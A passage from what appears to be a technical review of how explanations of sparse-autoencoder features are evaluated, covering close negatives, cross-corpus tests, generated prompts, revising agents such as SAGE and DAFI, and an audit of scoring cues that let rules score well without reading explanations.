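| The word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
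| "Stop" after a negative contraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Bus-stop passages show that the second explanation is too broad, but only passages from the neighboring feature show that the third is too. The last explanation is too narrow, yet it has a perfect discrimination score because the test leaves out the "won't stop" passages that it misses. A different neighbor might reveal the mistake. If g fired only on bus stops, the test would include the "won't stop" passages and the score would fall to 0.80. A high discrimination score doesn't show that an explanation covers all of a feature's activity, and McCann recommends using the discrimination score alongside the existing scores.

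The score is also undefined when g fires only on texts that also activate f, as a feature for "won't stop" would, because there is then no t⁻. Large dictionaries probably contain many such pairs, since a general feature and a more specific one often coexist.

McCann suggests eight neighbors with four pairs each and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. He seems to count detection as a single call to the judge. With 32 pairs, the judge reads 64 texts, fewer than the 200 passages per feature that Paulo and colleagues use for detection, so the amount of computation is not a serious obstacle. But McCann has not run the score on any features, so his results don't show how well real explanations would do, or whether their ranking would change if the neighbors were chosen differently. He conjectures that the ranking would be reasonably stable.

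His alternative, which takes fewer resources, is to divide an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share it. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This division penalizes a true explanation for harmless repetition across layers. An explainer could also easily evade the penalty and recover the full score by adding a different meaningless word to each explanation.

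### When a close negative is unfair

A close negative is useful only if the feature is inactive because the text differs from those that activate it. But in an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations on each token, a feature can respond to its usual pattern and still be set to zero because k other features responded more strongly. A correct explanation of the pattern would then wrongly predict that the feature is active.

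Feature absorption causes similar errors. A general feature sometimes fails to fire on particular tokens because a more specific feature fires there instead. Suppose a feature for color words is inactive on "crimson" because "crimson" has its own feature. A passage about a crimson coat would be an obvious close negative, and the explanation "color words" would wrongly predict that the feature fires there. But "color words, except 'crimson'" would be an odd account of what the feature represents, and the full list of exceptions might be long and arbitrary. Neighbor tests are especially likely to include such passages because they use text where a related feature fires and this one doesn't.

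The random and harder scores are also useful for different purposes. The explanation "court cases" can help someone search a dictionary for features related to the law even if it fits 50 features, but a claim that a model used one of those features to reach an answer requires an explanation that distinguishes it from the other 49. Neither score measures precision on ordinary text, which depends on how common the close negatives are there.

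EleutherAI found that accuracy rose steadily as the neighbors became more distant, so a tester can get almost any score between chance and the random-negative result by choosing how similar the negatives are. A score on "hard" negatives means little unless the researchers report how they chose those negatives. They also need to check that the negatives are harder than random ones. For the 100 most important features of Qwen-2.5-7B's standard SAE, with Mistral writing the explanations, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a higher score on the supposedly harder negatives (0.625) than on the random ones (0.586).

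We can check whether a standard is too strict by seeing whether any explanation can meet it. The explainer could revise the explanation using some of the close negatives that the scorer got wrong, as OpenAI did with counterexamples, and the scorer could then test the revision on new negatives of the same kind. If the score rises, the first explanation was too broad. If repeated revisions don't help and a person can't see a pattern in the inactive passages either, the gaps are more likely to come from the feature than from the explanation.

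## Does an explanation hold for text it was not built from?

An explainer can fit an explanation to the passages it reads, so a fair test needs other text. That text can come from the same corpus, a different corpus, or a language model that writes passages to test the explanation.

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but the explainer sees only examples from music reviews, such as the title "Don't Stop Believin'". The explanation "songs by Journey" would fail on other reviews from the same corpus, because the feature also fires on Fleetwood Mac's "Don't Stop". "Song titles containing 'don't stop'" would pass there but fail on a parenting forum, where people write "don't stop reading to them". If neither corpus contains "won't stop", the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would pass both tests, and only a prompt written to include "won't stop" would show that it is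 too narrow.

### Unseen passages from the same corpus

The usual precaution is a disjoint split, in which the explainer reads one set of passages and the scorer receives another. Each document should go entirely into one set, and duplicates should be removed so that a copied paragraph doesn't appear in both. Scoring on separate passages can refute an explanation that depends on a coincidence among the few dozen passages the explainer read.

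The split helps much less if both sets contain only the strongest activations, because explanations written from those tend to miss the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 features to compare three ways of choosing the explainer's passages: the strongest activating passages, a random sample of activating passages, or a sample spread evenly across the activation distribution. The test passages always came from all ten deciles of the distribution. The table gives the median scores.

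| Passages given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Evenly spread | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Explanations written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting inactive text, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. Overall, they scored slightly lower on fuzzing and detection. They scored higher on the embedding metric, perhaps because they name a clearer subject. These differences are small compared with the variation between features: the middle half of the fuzzing scores spans almost 0.2 for each method.

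The choice of passages can matter much more for a single feature, and either choice can give the better explanation. Given the strongest passages, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole distribution, it also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the whole distribution led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. It is sensible to write both explanations, choose the one with the higher score, and score it again on fresh passages, as with best-of-k selection.

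The corpus also determines which features a researcher can explain. In the dictionary where 15% of features never fired in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, only 1% never fired on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources that is closer to the dictionary's training data.

### A different corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can seem to mean different things in different datasets. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied in BERT's last layer, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

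Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three text collections. In the Quora questions, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. An explanation written from any one collection would probably have passed a test on unseen sentences from the same collection.

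Two annotators looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. But both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the 33 sets from random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. A coherent set of top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

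Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar internal states, so those at the far end of any direction are often neighbors and share a topic. Each collection of sentences occupies a different region, so each has a different group of neighbors at the far end. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

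Some meanings carried over between collections. In any single collection, 23–30% of the combinations of a neuron and a word showed the word becoming steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The same was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of the combinations, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

A mixed corpus is only a partial remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, and each of its sets of top passages draws on at least two of the Pile's sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this could happen often. The ranges of the ten highest activations from two collections overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, merging the collections would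 have filled the top ten with sentences from one and hidden the pattern in the other, a problem that testing each corpus separately avoids.

### Prompts written to test an explanation

A corpus may not contain the text needed to distinguish two explanations, but a language model can write it. The clarity score uses sentences written to fit an explanation, and a fuller test adds similar texts that do not fit it. Unlike close negatives found in a corpus, generated texts can include one property without another that almost always accompanies it. Running the texts through the model that contains the feature gives the activations, so no scorer has to predict them, but a language model still determines which texts fit the explanation.

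Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, apply this idea to neurons in image models. An image generator receives the explanation as a prompt and produces, for example, 50 images. The researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, here the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

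MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the MAD is 4. Unlike the AUC, which depends only on which image has the higher activation, the MAD also reflects the size of the difference.

The researchers checked the method on output neurons whose correct label is known, with 50 neurons from each of four models. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. They also found that generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class.

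This check covers only familiar objects. The explanation method MILAN had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 across six models, and Kopf and colleagues point out that it often writes explanations such as "white areas" or "nothing". An image generator can't easily draw those, so a low score may reflect the generator's limits as well as a bad explanation. INVERT, another method, chooses its explanations by AUC, which gives it an advantage when AUC is the test. *LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy as a benchmark and raises a similar concern, because it also generates images of candidate concepts while searching for an explanation.

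### Agents that test and revise

Sentences written to test an explanation can also help revise it. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) have GPT-5 write several explanations of an SAE feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly. GPT-5 then writes a sentence to test each explanation, reads the feature's activation on that sentence, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries a different sentence.

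Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of features, listed one feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not activate on test sentences with "won't" and "don't", and the revised explanation mentions only "can't". Another feature's explanation described multithreading and locks. That feature activated on locks in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

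The study scores each explanation on generative and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share of sentences that activate the feature at more than half the maximum found in its ten strongest passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out passages with high, medium and low activations. The researchers tested ten features per layer, in four layers of each of three models. Averaged over these 12 layers, SAGE's explanations scored 0.59 for generative accuracy and 0.71 for predictive accuracy, compared with 0.30 and 0.64 for the Neuronpedia explanations.

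An explanation can fit natural passages fairly well and still be too vague to produce text that activates the feature, as with the feature described as "belt". The generative test is also strict, since a sentence that activates the feature at 40% of its maximum counts as a failure. It also favors SAGE, which revised its explanations using the same kind of sentence. The gain in predictive accuracy is smaller, but it is better evidence that the explanations improved.

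In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, introduced DAFI, an agent that explains both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. Its test of the first part adds negative examples. A language model writes positive prompts, which should activate the feature, and boundary prompts, which are close in meaning but should not. With τ as the activation threshold, the scores are:

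activation coverage (A) = share of positive prompts with an activation above τ

boundary rejection (B) = share of boundary prompts with an activation of τ or less

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

The input score is the harmonic mean of coverage and rejection. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, SAGE's explanations had 84.6% coverage and 72.8% rejection, for an input score of 78.3%. DAFI's had 91.6% coverage and 91.2% rejection, for a score of 91.4%. SAGE's weaker result on boundary prompts suggests that some of its explanations were still too broad. But DAFI revised its explanations to raise these scores, so the comparison favors DAFI.

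### Testing supposed reasoning features

Written prompts are especially useful for testing ambitious explanations. Several studies have identified "reasoning features" by looking for features that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that the two kinds of text also differ in wording. A feature that fires on "Wait" or "Let" would therefore pass the same test.

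The researchers tested this on six models and two sets of reasoning texts, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. They used 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of texts. For each one, they took the 100 features whose peak activations differed most between the reasoning texts and ordinary text from the Pile.

The first test inserts a few of the tokens that activate a feature most into ordinary text. In one version, the researchers add three tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or replace existing words with them. In others, they insert short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They measure the effect with Cohen's d:

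d = (average activation with the tokens − average without them) / pooled standard deviation

In each of the 22 configurations, the tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least a small amount. The next table combines the 14 configurations that the study reports most fully, with 1,400 candidates in total. Some features may appear twice because the two sets of reasoning texts use the same layers.

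| Effect of the inserted tokens | d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| None established | below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Even a "large" effect does not mean that the tokens always activate the feature. If both groups of activations followed normal distributions with the same spread, a d of 0.8 would mean that a text with the tokens activates the feature more strongly than a text without them 71% of the time. The researchers also classify each feature by its strongest result across the different ways of inserting tokens, which makes a small effect easier to find.

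The second test covers features that the tokens did not explain. The researchers examined 248 of the 364 such candidates in these 14 configurations, taking at most 20 from each configuration. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might detect and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is a text without reasoning that activates the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning text that keeps the reasoning but lowers the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

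The study classifies none of the 248 features as a reasoning feature, and classifies 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Many fired on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or formal phrases such as "We are given". They fired on such phrases even in text without reasoning, and stayed inactive when a paraphrase left the phrases out. Amplifying three of the highest-ranked features at one layer didn't improve the model's results on either of two reasoning benchmarks, though the researchers treat this only as a supplementary check.

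Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a dictionary might favor such phrases. In their simplified model, reasoning text adds a fixed cue of size a to the internal state, along with a varied part of total size b spread over m directions. The penalty on total activation, with strength λ, reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a − λ/2. The varied part has a typical size of only b/√m in each direction, so most of it disappears when m is large. With u = λ√m / (2b), the average share of its squared size that remains is at most:

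(2/u) × φ(u), where φ is the standard normal density

If a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and m = 100, the cue keeps 0.8 of its size, but the varied part keeps at most 5.4% of its squared size. This calculation assumes that the dictionary already contains exactly the right directions, so it shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that trained SAEs behave this way.

The experiments are strong evidence that a contrast between two corpora is not enough to justify calling these features "reasoning". They don't rule out that a model represents reasoning across many features, or that one feature mixes a cue with some aspect of reasoning. The search for counterexamples is also a very strict test, because a feature that tracks reasoning in 95% of ordinary text could still fail if Gemini found enough of the exceptions. Running the same search on features with well-established explanations, such as Arabic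 script, would show how often a good explanation passes.

### Why generated prompts favor narrow explanations

A model that writes positive examples from an explanation can only write the cases the explanation describes. Activation coverage, like clarity, therefore measures precision but not recall. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" gets a perfect score although it misses every passage where the feature activates on "won't stop".

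Boundary prompts reveal the omission only if their writer happens to include the omitted meaning. If the prompts are all about bus stops, boundary rejection and the input score are both 1. If half of them contain "won't stop", rejection falls to 0.5 and the input score to 0.67. An omitted meaning unrelated to the explained one will rarely appear, because boundary prompts are supposed to be close in meaning to the explanation.

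In one of DAFI's own examples, Neuronpedia provided 45 activating passages for a feature, and the active token was usually the English word "the". The researchers then ran almost every token in the model's vocabulary through the model, one at a time, and found 22 others that activate the feature, including "InThe" and "Nella". An explanation that names only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" had perfect coverage and perfect boundary rejection, even though it leaves out "the".

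Revision can make explanations narrower still. DAFI's instructions are to narrow the explanation to the observed pattern and write new positive prompts when coverage is low, and to add explicit exclusions when boundary rejection is low. Some of SAGE's final explanations read like lists of test results. One names "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" and excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". It may be correct, but it has to be tested on new words to tell whether it describes a pattern or just the examples that GPT-5 tried. To measure what an explanation misses, a tester needs natural passages from the feature's whole activation range.

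### Unnatural prompts and repeated revision

Generated sentences are often shorter and more explicit than natural text. SAGE's instructions for additional tests specify sentences of three to ten words, which may be too short to activate a feature that depends on an earlier paragraph. DAFI reports an extreme case in which none of 255,994 tokens activated a particular feature on its own, but 39 did after the word "Despite", including "soundness" and "flawless". A single failed prompt therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the prompt may have lacked the necessary context.

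Test text can also be too artificial. Inserting "Wait" at random into a recipe produces text that the model rarely saw in training, so an activation there doesn't show how often the feature fires on ordinary recipes. CoSy compares generated images with real images of the same class, a useful precaution that researchers could also take with text.

Repeated revision creates another problem, because the prompts gradually become part of the evidence the explanation was built from. Writing fresh prompts in each round prevents the agent from memorizing the old ones, but each new set gives a mediocre explanation another chance to pass. DAFI requires at least 80% on both coverage and boundary rejection. If an explanation is right about only 60% of each kind of prompt and is tested on five of each, it has an 11% chance of getting at least four right in both groups. The chance of passing at least once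 rises to 30% with three independent attempts and 70% with ten. DAFI uses an average of 2.9 rounds per feature, with a maximum of ten, and keeps the result that does best on the scores it reports.

Liu and colleagues use held-out features to test whether the agent learns from experience. After it had explained 120 features, the share of new features that passed all its tests, including the tests of the output, rose from 58% to 92%. This is evidence that its strategies carry over to other features. But the agent revised each new explanation against the same kind of prompts that determined its score. A final test on prompts that a different model writes only after the last revision would remove the advantage of repeated attempts.

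## Can a score be earned without reading the explanation?

The way a tester prepares a passage can reveal the right answer, even when the passage is new to the explainer. If every activating passage were in capital letters, a scorer could get a perfect score without knowing anything about the feature. Chen examined test items from four public pipelines and found less obvious cues in three of them. The cues are the marks on the tokens, the point where the software cuts a passage, and the mixture of top and random passages.

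Other language-model tests have had the same problem. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that got many answers right from the hypotheses alone, because the crowd workers who wrote them had left patterns in the wording. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports similar baselines for ten datasets and recommends including one with every future dataset.

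### A baseline and a control

An explanation-free rule, such as "the ninth token is active," predicts the answer from how the tester built the item. It can use a token's position, the set of marked tokens, or which passage a token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words of the passage.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions. With the real explanation, the scorer must beat the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, tested on the same items. With a shuffled explanation, taken from a different feature, the scorer must do no better than that rule. Researchers should choose the rules in advance, because picking the best one afterwards inflates its score, as in best-of-k selection.

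Shuffled explanations were already a common control. Paulo and colleagues found that random explanations had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, about the same as guessing, and −0.02 on simulation. Their scorer was therefore not following a cue and ignoring the explanation. But a scorer could still use both, for instance by rejecting everything when the explanation is about an unrelated subject and relying on the marks when the subject fits. The explanation-free baseline shows how much of the score such a cue could supply.

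A correct explanation can fail Chen's standard. If a token's position gives the answer 98% of the time, a scorer that carefully applies a good explanation but ignores position may still score below the position rule. An imprecise explanation can also pass. "The word 'stop'" could easily beat both a position rule and a shuffled explanation about tax law, so researchers still need close negatives.

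Even consistent scores need to be compared with this baseline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much a feature's score changes when researchers paraphrase the explanation, sample different passages or switch explainers. A rule that ignores the explanation would produce exactly the same score for every paraphrase, so it would look perfectly reliable on the paraphrase test.

### The number of marks

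Neuronpedia stores the individual answers from its fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit an explanation. Chen analyzed 1,001 of these runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did 500 runs each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did one. A typical run has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones.

In the activating passages, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. The inactive passages have no active tokens, so in each one the software marks as many random tokens as the activating passages have active tokens on average, rounded up. EleutherAI used a similar average in its first version of fuzzing.

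Each inactive passage gets as many marks as activating passages have active tokens on average, but individual activating passages may rarely have that many marks. Suppose 14 activating passages have one active token and six have three, all strong enough to be marked. The average is 1.6, which rounds up to two. Every inactive passage then has two marks, while the activating passages have one or three, so rejecting every passage with two marks gets every answer right. Weak activations widen the difference, because they count toward the average but fall below the 30% threshold for a mark.

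In real runs, a score can be earned without reading the explanation. For one feature, every activating passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two. Across all the runs, a rule that rejected any passage with the same number of marks as the inactive passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

That rule has an unfair advantage, because the scorer doesn't know how many marks the inactive passages have. Chen therefore tried rules that use only the visible marks. One accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. Another accepts any passage whose marks form one unbroken stretch. Chen devised these rules after seeing the first results, then tested them unchanged on 500 other features from the same dictionary.

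| Rule or scorer | First 500 features | Other 500 features |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the inactive passages' known mark count | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| Marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 |

The rule about unbroken stretches is the more realistic shortcut for a scorer, who can apply it to a single passage. Applying the rule about the most heavily marked passage requires the marks from the whole run, but the scorer judges only five passages at a time.

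The evidence from other pipelines is more limited. In 27 newer runs for 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the rule that used the known count scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but neither rule based on visible marks clearly beat them. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, always marks the same position in its wrongly marked passages. In one of its modes, a rule based on a single position scored 0.994, although Chen chose that position after seeing the data. The fourth pipeline, the SAEBench benchmark, shows passages without marks, so these rules don't apply.

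### The position of the peak

Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are usually 17 tokens long, and the software centers each activating passage on the token where the feature activates most strongly. That token is the ninth in 91.3% of these passages. Without reading the explanation, predicting an activation of 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

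Such a high correlation follows from the way the passages are cut. If a feature is active only on middle tokens, the correlation is:

r = √[(1 − c) / (1 − c + κ²)]

Here c is the share of tokens that are in the middle of a passage, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on those tokens divided by the average activation on them. Suppose the activation on the middle token is 1 in 20 passages and 0 in the other five. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so κ is 0.5. With c = 1/17, the correlation is 0.89. Real features score lower because their peaks vary in strength and neighboring tokens may also be active. The 0.732 is the score that predictions based only on position could get on these passages. It doesn't show that a published score is inflated, because Neuronpedia doesn't store simulation scores for them.

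The position of the marks can also help with fuzzing. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, slightly higher than the rule based on mark counts. This result is less certain because the stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring code. That code resets its random number generator before marking each inactive passage and so keeps choosing the same positions. If the positions had been random for each passage, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. Chen ran a copy of the scoring software and got the same marks on all 50,699 items checked, but the version that Neuronpedia originally used is unknown. The rule based on mark counts doesn't depend on these positions.

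### Knowing which passages are active

Chen measured how much of a simulation score can come from recognizing the active passages. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's study, Chen used each passage's real average activation as the prediction for every token in it. These predictions do not distinguish between tokens within a passage, but their average correlation with the real activations was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

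No scorer could know the real averages, so 0.288 is a ceiling for predictions that are constant within each passage. But a scorer could get most of that correlation from the order of the passages in OpenAI's files, which list the five top passages first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's for 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen found this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order, so it can't have used the rule.

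Credit for recognizing the right passages can be legitimate. If an explanation says that a neuron responds to legal terms, the scorer should predict more activity in a court judgment than in a recipe. But a single correlation doesn't show whether the scorer also found the right words in the judgment. Chen separates the two with this formula:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The two terms split the score into the parts earned within and between passages, respectively. To get r_w, one subtracts each passage's average from its tokens' activations, separately for the real and predicted values, and correlates the remainders. r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, with longer passages weighted more heavily. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

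Suppose a test has two passages of four tokens, and the real activations are 0 0 8 0 in the first and 0 0 0 0 in the second. The passage averages are 2 and 0, and the overall average is 1. The variation between passages is 4 × (2 − 1)² + 4 × (0 − 1)² = 8, out of a total variation of 56, so η is √(8/56), or 0.38. The table gives rounded results for three sets of predictions.

| First passage | Second passage | Within part | Between part | Score | r_w |
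|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 0 0 8 0 | 0 0 8 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 2 2 2 2 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | undefined |

The first two rows have the same score for different reasons. In the first, the scorer identifies the active passage but doesn't distinguish between two tokens. In the second, it identifies the right token but predicts just as much activity in the inactive passage. In the third row, the scorer has information only about which passage is active, and its score equals η, the highest score possible with that information alone.

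Chen gave GPT-4's explanations of the 400 neurons to Jev, the commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev's average correlation was 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, and it fell to 0.017 with shuffled explanations. But 0.027 of Jev's lead came from the between-passage part of the correlation and only 0.010 from the within-passage part. Both models scored below the rule based on file order, so their overall correlations alone can't show that they found the right tokens. The values of r_w, 0.165 for Jev and 0.143 for GPT-4, are better evidence, because a rule that treats all tokens in a passage alike can't produce them.

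### Removing the cues

Each cue needs a different repair. For fuzzing, testers can give the inactive passages the same pattern of marks as the activating ones. Chen proves that a rule based only on the marks can't have a balanced accuracy above:

(1 + T) / 2

T is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose all of the inactive passages and 20% of the activating ones have two marks. T for the number of marks is then 0.8, and the best rule that uses only that number scores 0.9. If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, T is zero and every such rule scores 0.5.

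Chen copied the marks from an activating passage of the same length onto each inactive passage. This lowered the score of the rule based on mark counts from 0.969 to 0.499, and the score of the rule based on the middle token from 0.979 to 0.494.

Joining four of Neuronpedia's short passages into a longer one was not enough to remove the position cue, because the peaks still fell in the middle of each piece. A rule that predicted activity at those four points scored 0.496, and Jev did no better, at 0.476.

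For a cleaner test, Chen cut new 64-token passages from a collection of web pages, about ten for each of 49 features. Half of each feature's passages were random, and the other half contained an activating token at a random position. Predicting activity at the midpoint of these passages gave a correlation of only 0.003.

New passages also require new activations, which can be badly wrong if the text lacks the special starting token that the dictionary requires. When Chen recomputed the activations for Neuronpedia's own passages, their median correlation with the published values was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it. Without the token, the first ordinary word takes on an unusually large internal state and accounts for most of the dictionary's total activation.

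The next table gives the average correlations on the clean passages. For comparison, it includes two sets of predictions made from the real activations, which no scorer has access to.

| Basis of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
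| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the real activations | 0.171 |
| Real average activation of each passage | 0.166 |

Jev meets both of Chen's conditions. It scored higher with the real explanation than with a shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features, and beat both sets of predictions based on real activations. Most of its score, 0.285 of the 0.331, comes from the within-passage part, so Jev did more than identify which passages were active.

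Llama 3.1 8B also used the explanations, scoring higher than its shuffled control for 41 features. Its average score was above that of the best position for each feature, but it scored higher on only 25 of the 49 features, so the two are hard to tell apart. The best position is a much harder standard than Chen's, because choosing it requires knowing the answers.

Llama's result matters because Jev is a closed commercial model. Its developer hasn't disclosed its architecture or training data, so other researchers can't check why it does well. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that a model of this kind may choose an answer by its name rather than its definition, so Jev may not apply Chen's ten-level activity scale as intended. That can't explain the gap between real and shuffled explanations, since the scale was the same for both. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, however, two openly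 available models of the same type did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones.

### Whether the scorers used the cues

A cue in the data affects a score only if the scorer uses it. Chen found no sign that the mark cues had raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main scorers in Neuronpedia's runs. When Chen reran Llama on the original passages, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.861. Matching the marks changed that by −0.001, with a 95% interval of −0.005 to 0.003. The rerun wasn't an exact copy of the original test, in which Llama scored 0.812, but Chen used the same new set-up for the original passages and the ones with matched marks.

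The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, which could mean that it relied on the cue, but passages with peaks away from the middle may also be harder to judge. In the new run, Llama accepted such passages 9 points less often, even though matching the marks left its score unchanged. Google retired Gemini 2.0 Flash before Chen could repeat the test with it, so Chen used Gemma 3 27B instead. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 once the cues were gone, whereas we'd expect it to fall if Gemma had relied on them. But a quarter of Gemma's responses were in an unusable format, so that comparison covers only 386 of the 500 features.

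Jev's simulation scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the clean ones. The gap could reflect position, length or the number of inactive passages, since the two sets differ in all three. Chen therefore varied length and centering separately for 43 features.

| Position of the peak | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter passages raised Jev's score by about 0.08, while centering the peak lowered it very slightly. Most of the drop seems to come from passage length. This is a reason for caution when comparing scores from different pipelines, but it isn't evidence that Jev used the position cue.

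### Whether the cues changed rankings

A cue that raises scores may raise them for all features alike and leave their order intact. To check this, Chen compared Jev's ranking of 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages with Jev's ranking on the clean passages and with the position rule's ranking. The Spearman correlations were 0.732 and 0.512, respectively. Chen had decided in advance to count the cue as harmful only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first, and it was not.

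This is weak evidence that the rankings are sound, because the criterion detects only severe distortion. In artificial rankings that mixed the position rule's scores with Jev's scores on clean passages, the criterion reported no harm until the position rule's weight reached about 60%. Chen also planted a position cue in real passages for half of the features, and the criterion reported no harm in any of 200 trials. The cue raised Jev's scores but hardly changed their order, so these trials don't show whether the criterion would detect a real reordering.

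One published comparison could be checked more directly. Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features from Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for one of 16,000. Chen found that the rule based on mark counts favors the smaller dictionary by 0.028, so a scorer that followed this cue would have narrowed the published gap. Matching the marks changed the gap between the dictionaries by only 0.004 with Llama as the scorer. However, Llama's scores slightly favored the smaller dictionary with either set of marks, so the result neither confirms nor overturns the published ranking.

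Chen doesn't claim that any published ranking is wrong, and the audit covers too little to show that all of them are correct. Only one of the dictionaries Chen examined had many stored fuzzing runs, and the ranking test and the passage-length comparison both used only Jev.

The cues may be more harmful when researchers train a scorer on the affected passages, because training rewards any pattern that helps. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from explanations and Neuronpedia's passages. Its average correlation on unseen features was 0.526. The same kind of model trained on the passages alone reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. The model trained with explanations did make some use of them, since a shuffled explanation cut its score by more than two thirds. But its score fell to 0.193 on the clean passages, even with the right explanations.

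## Can average scores show that one set of features is more interpretable than another?

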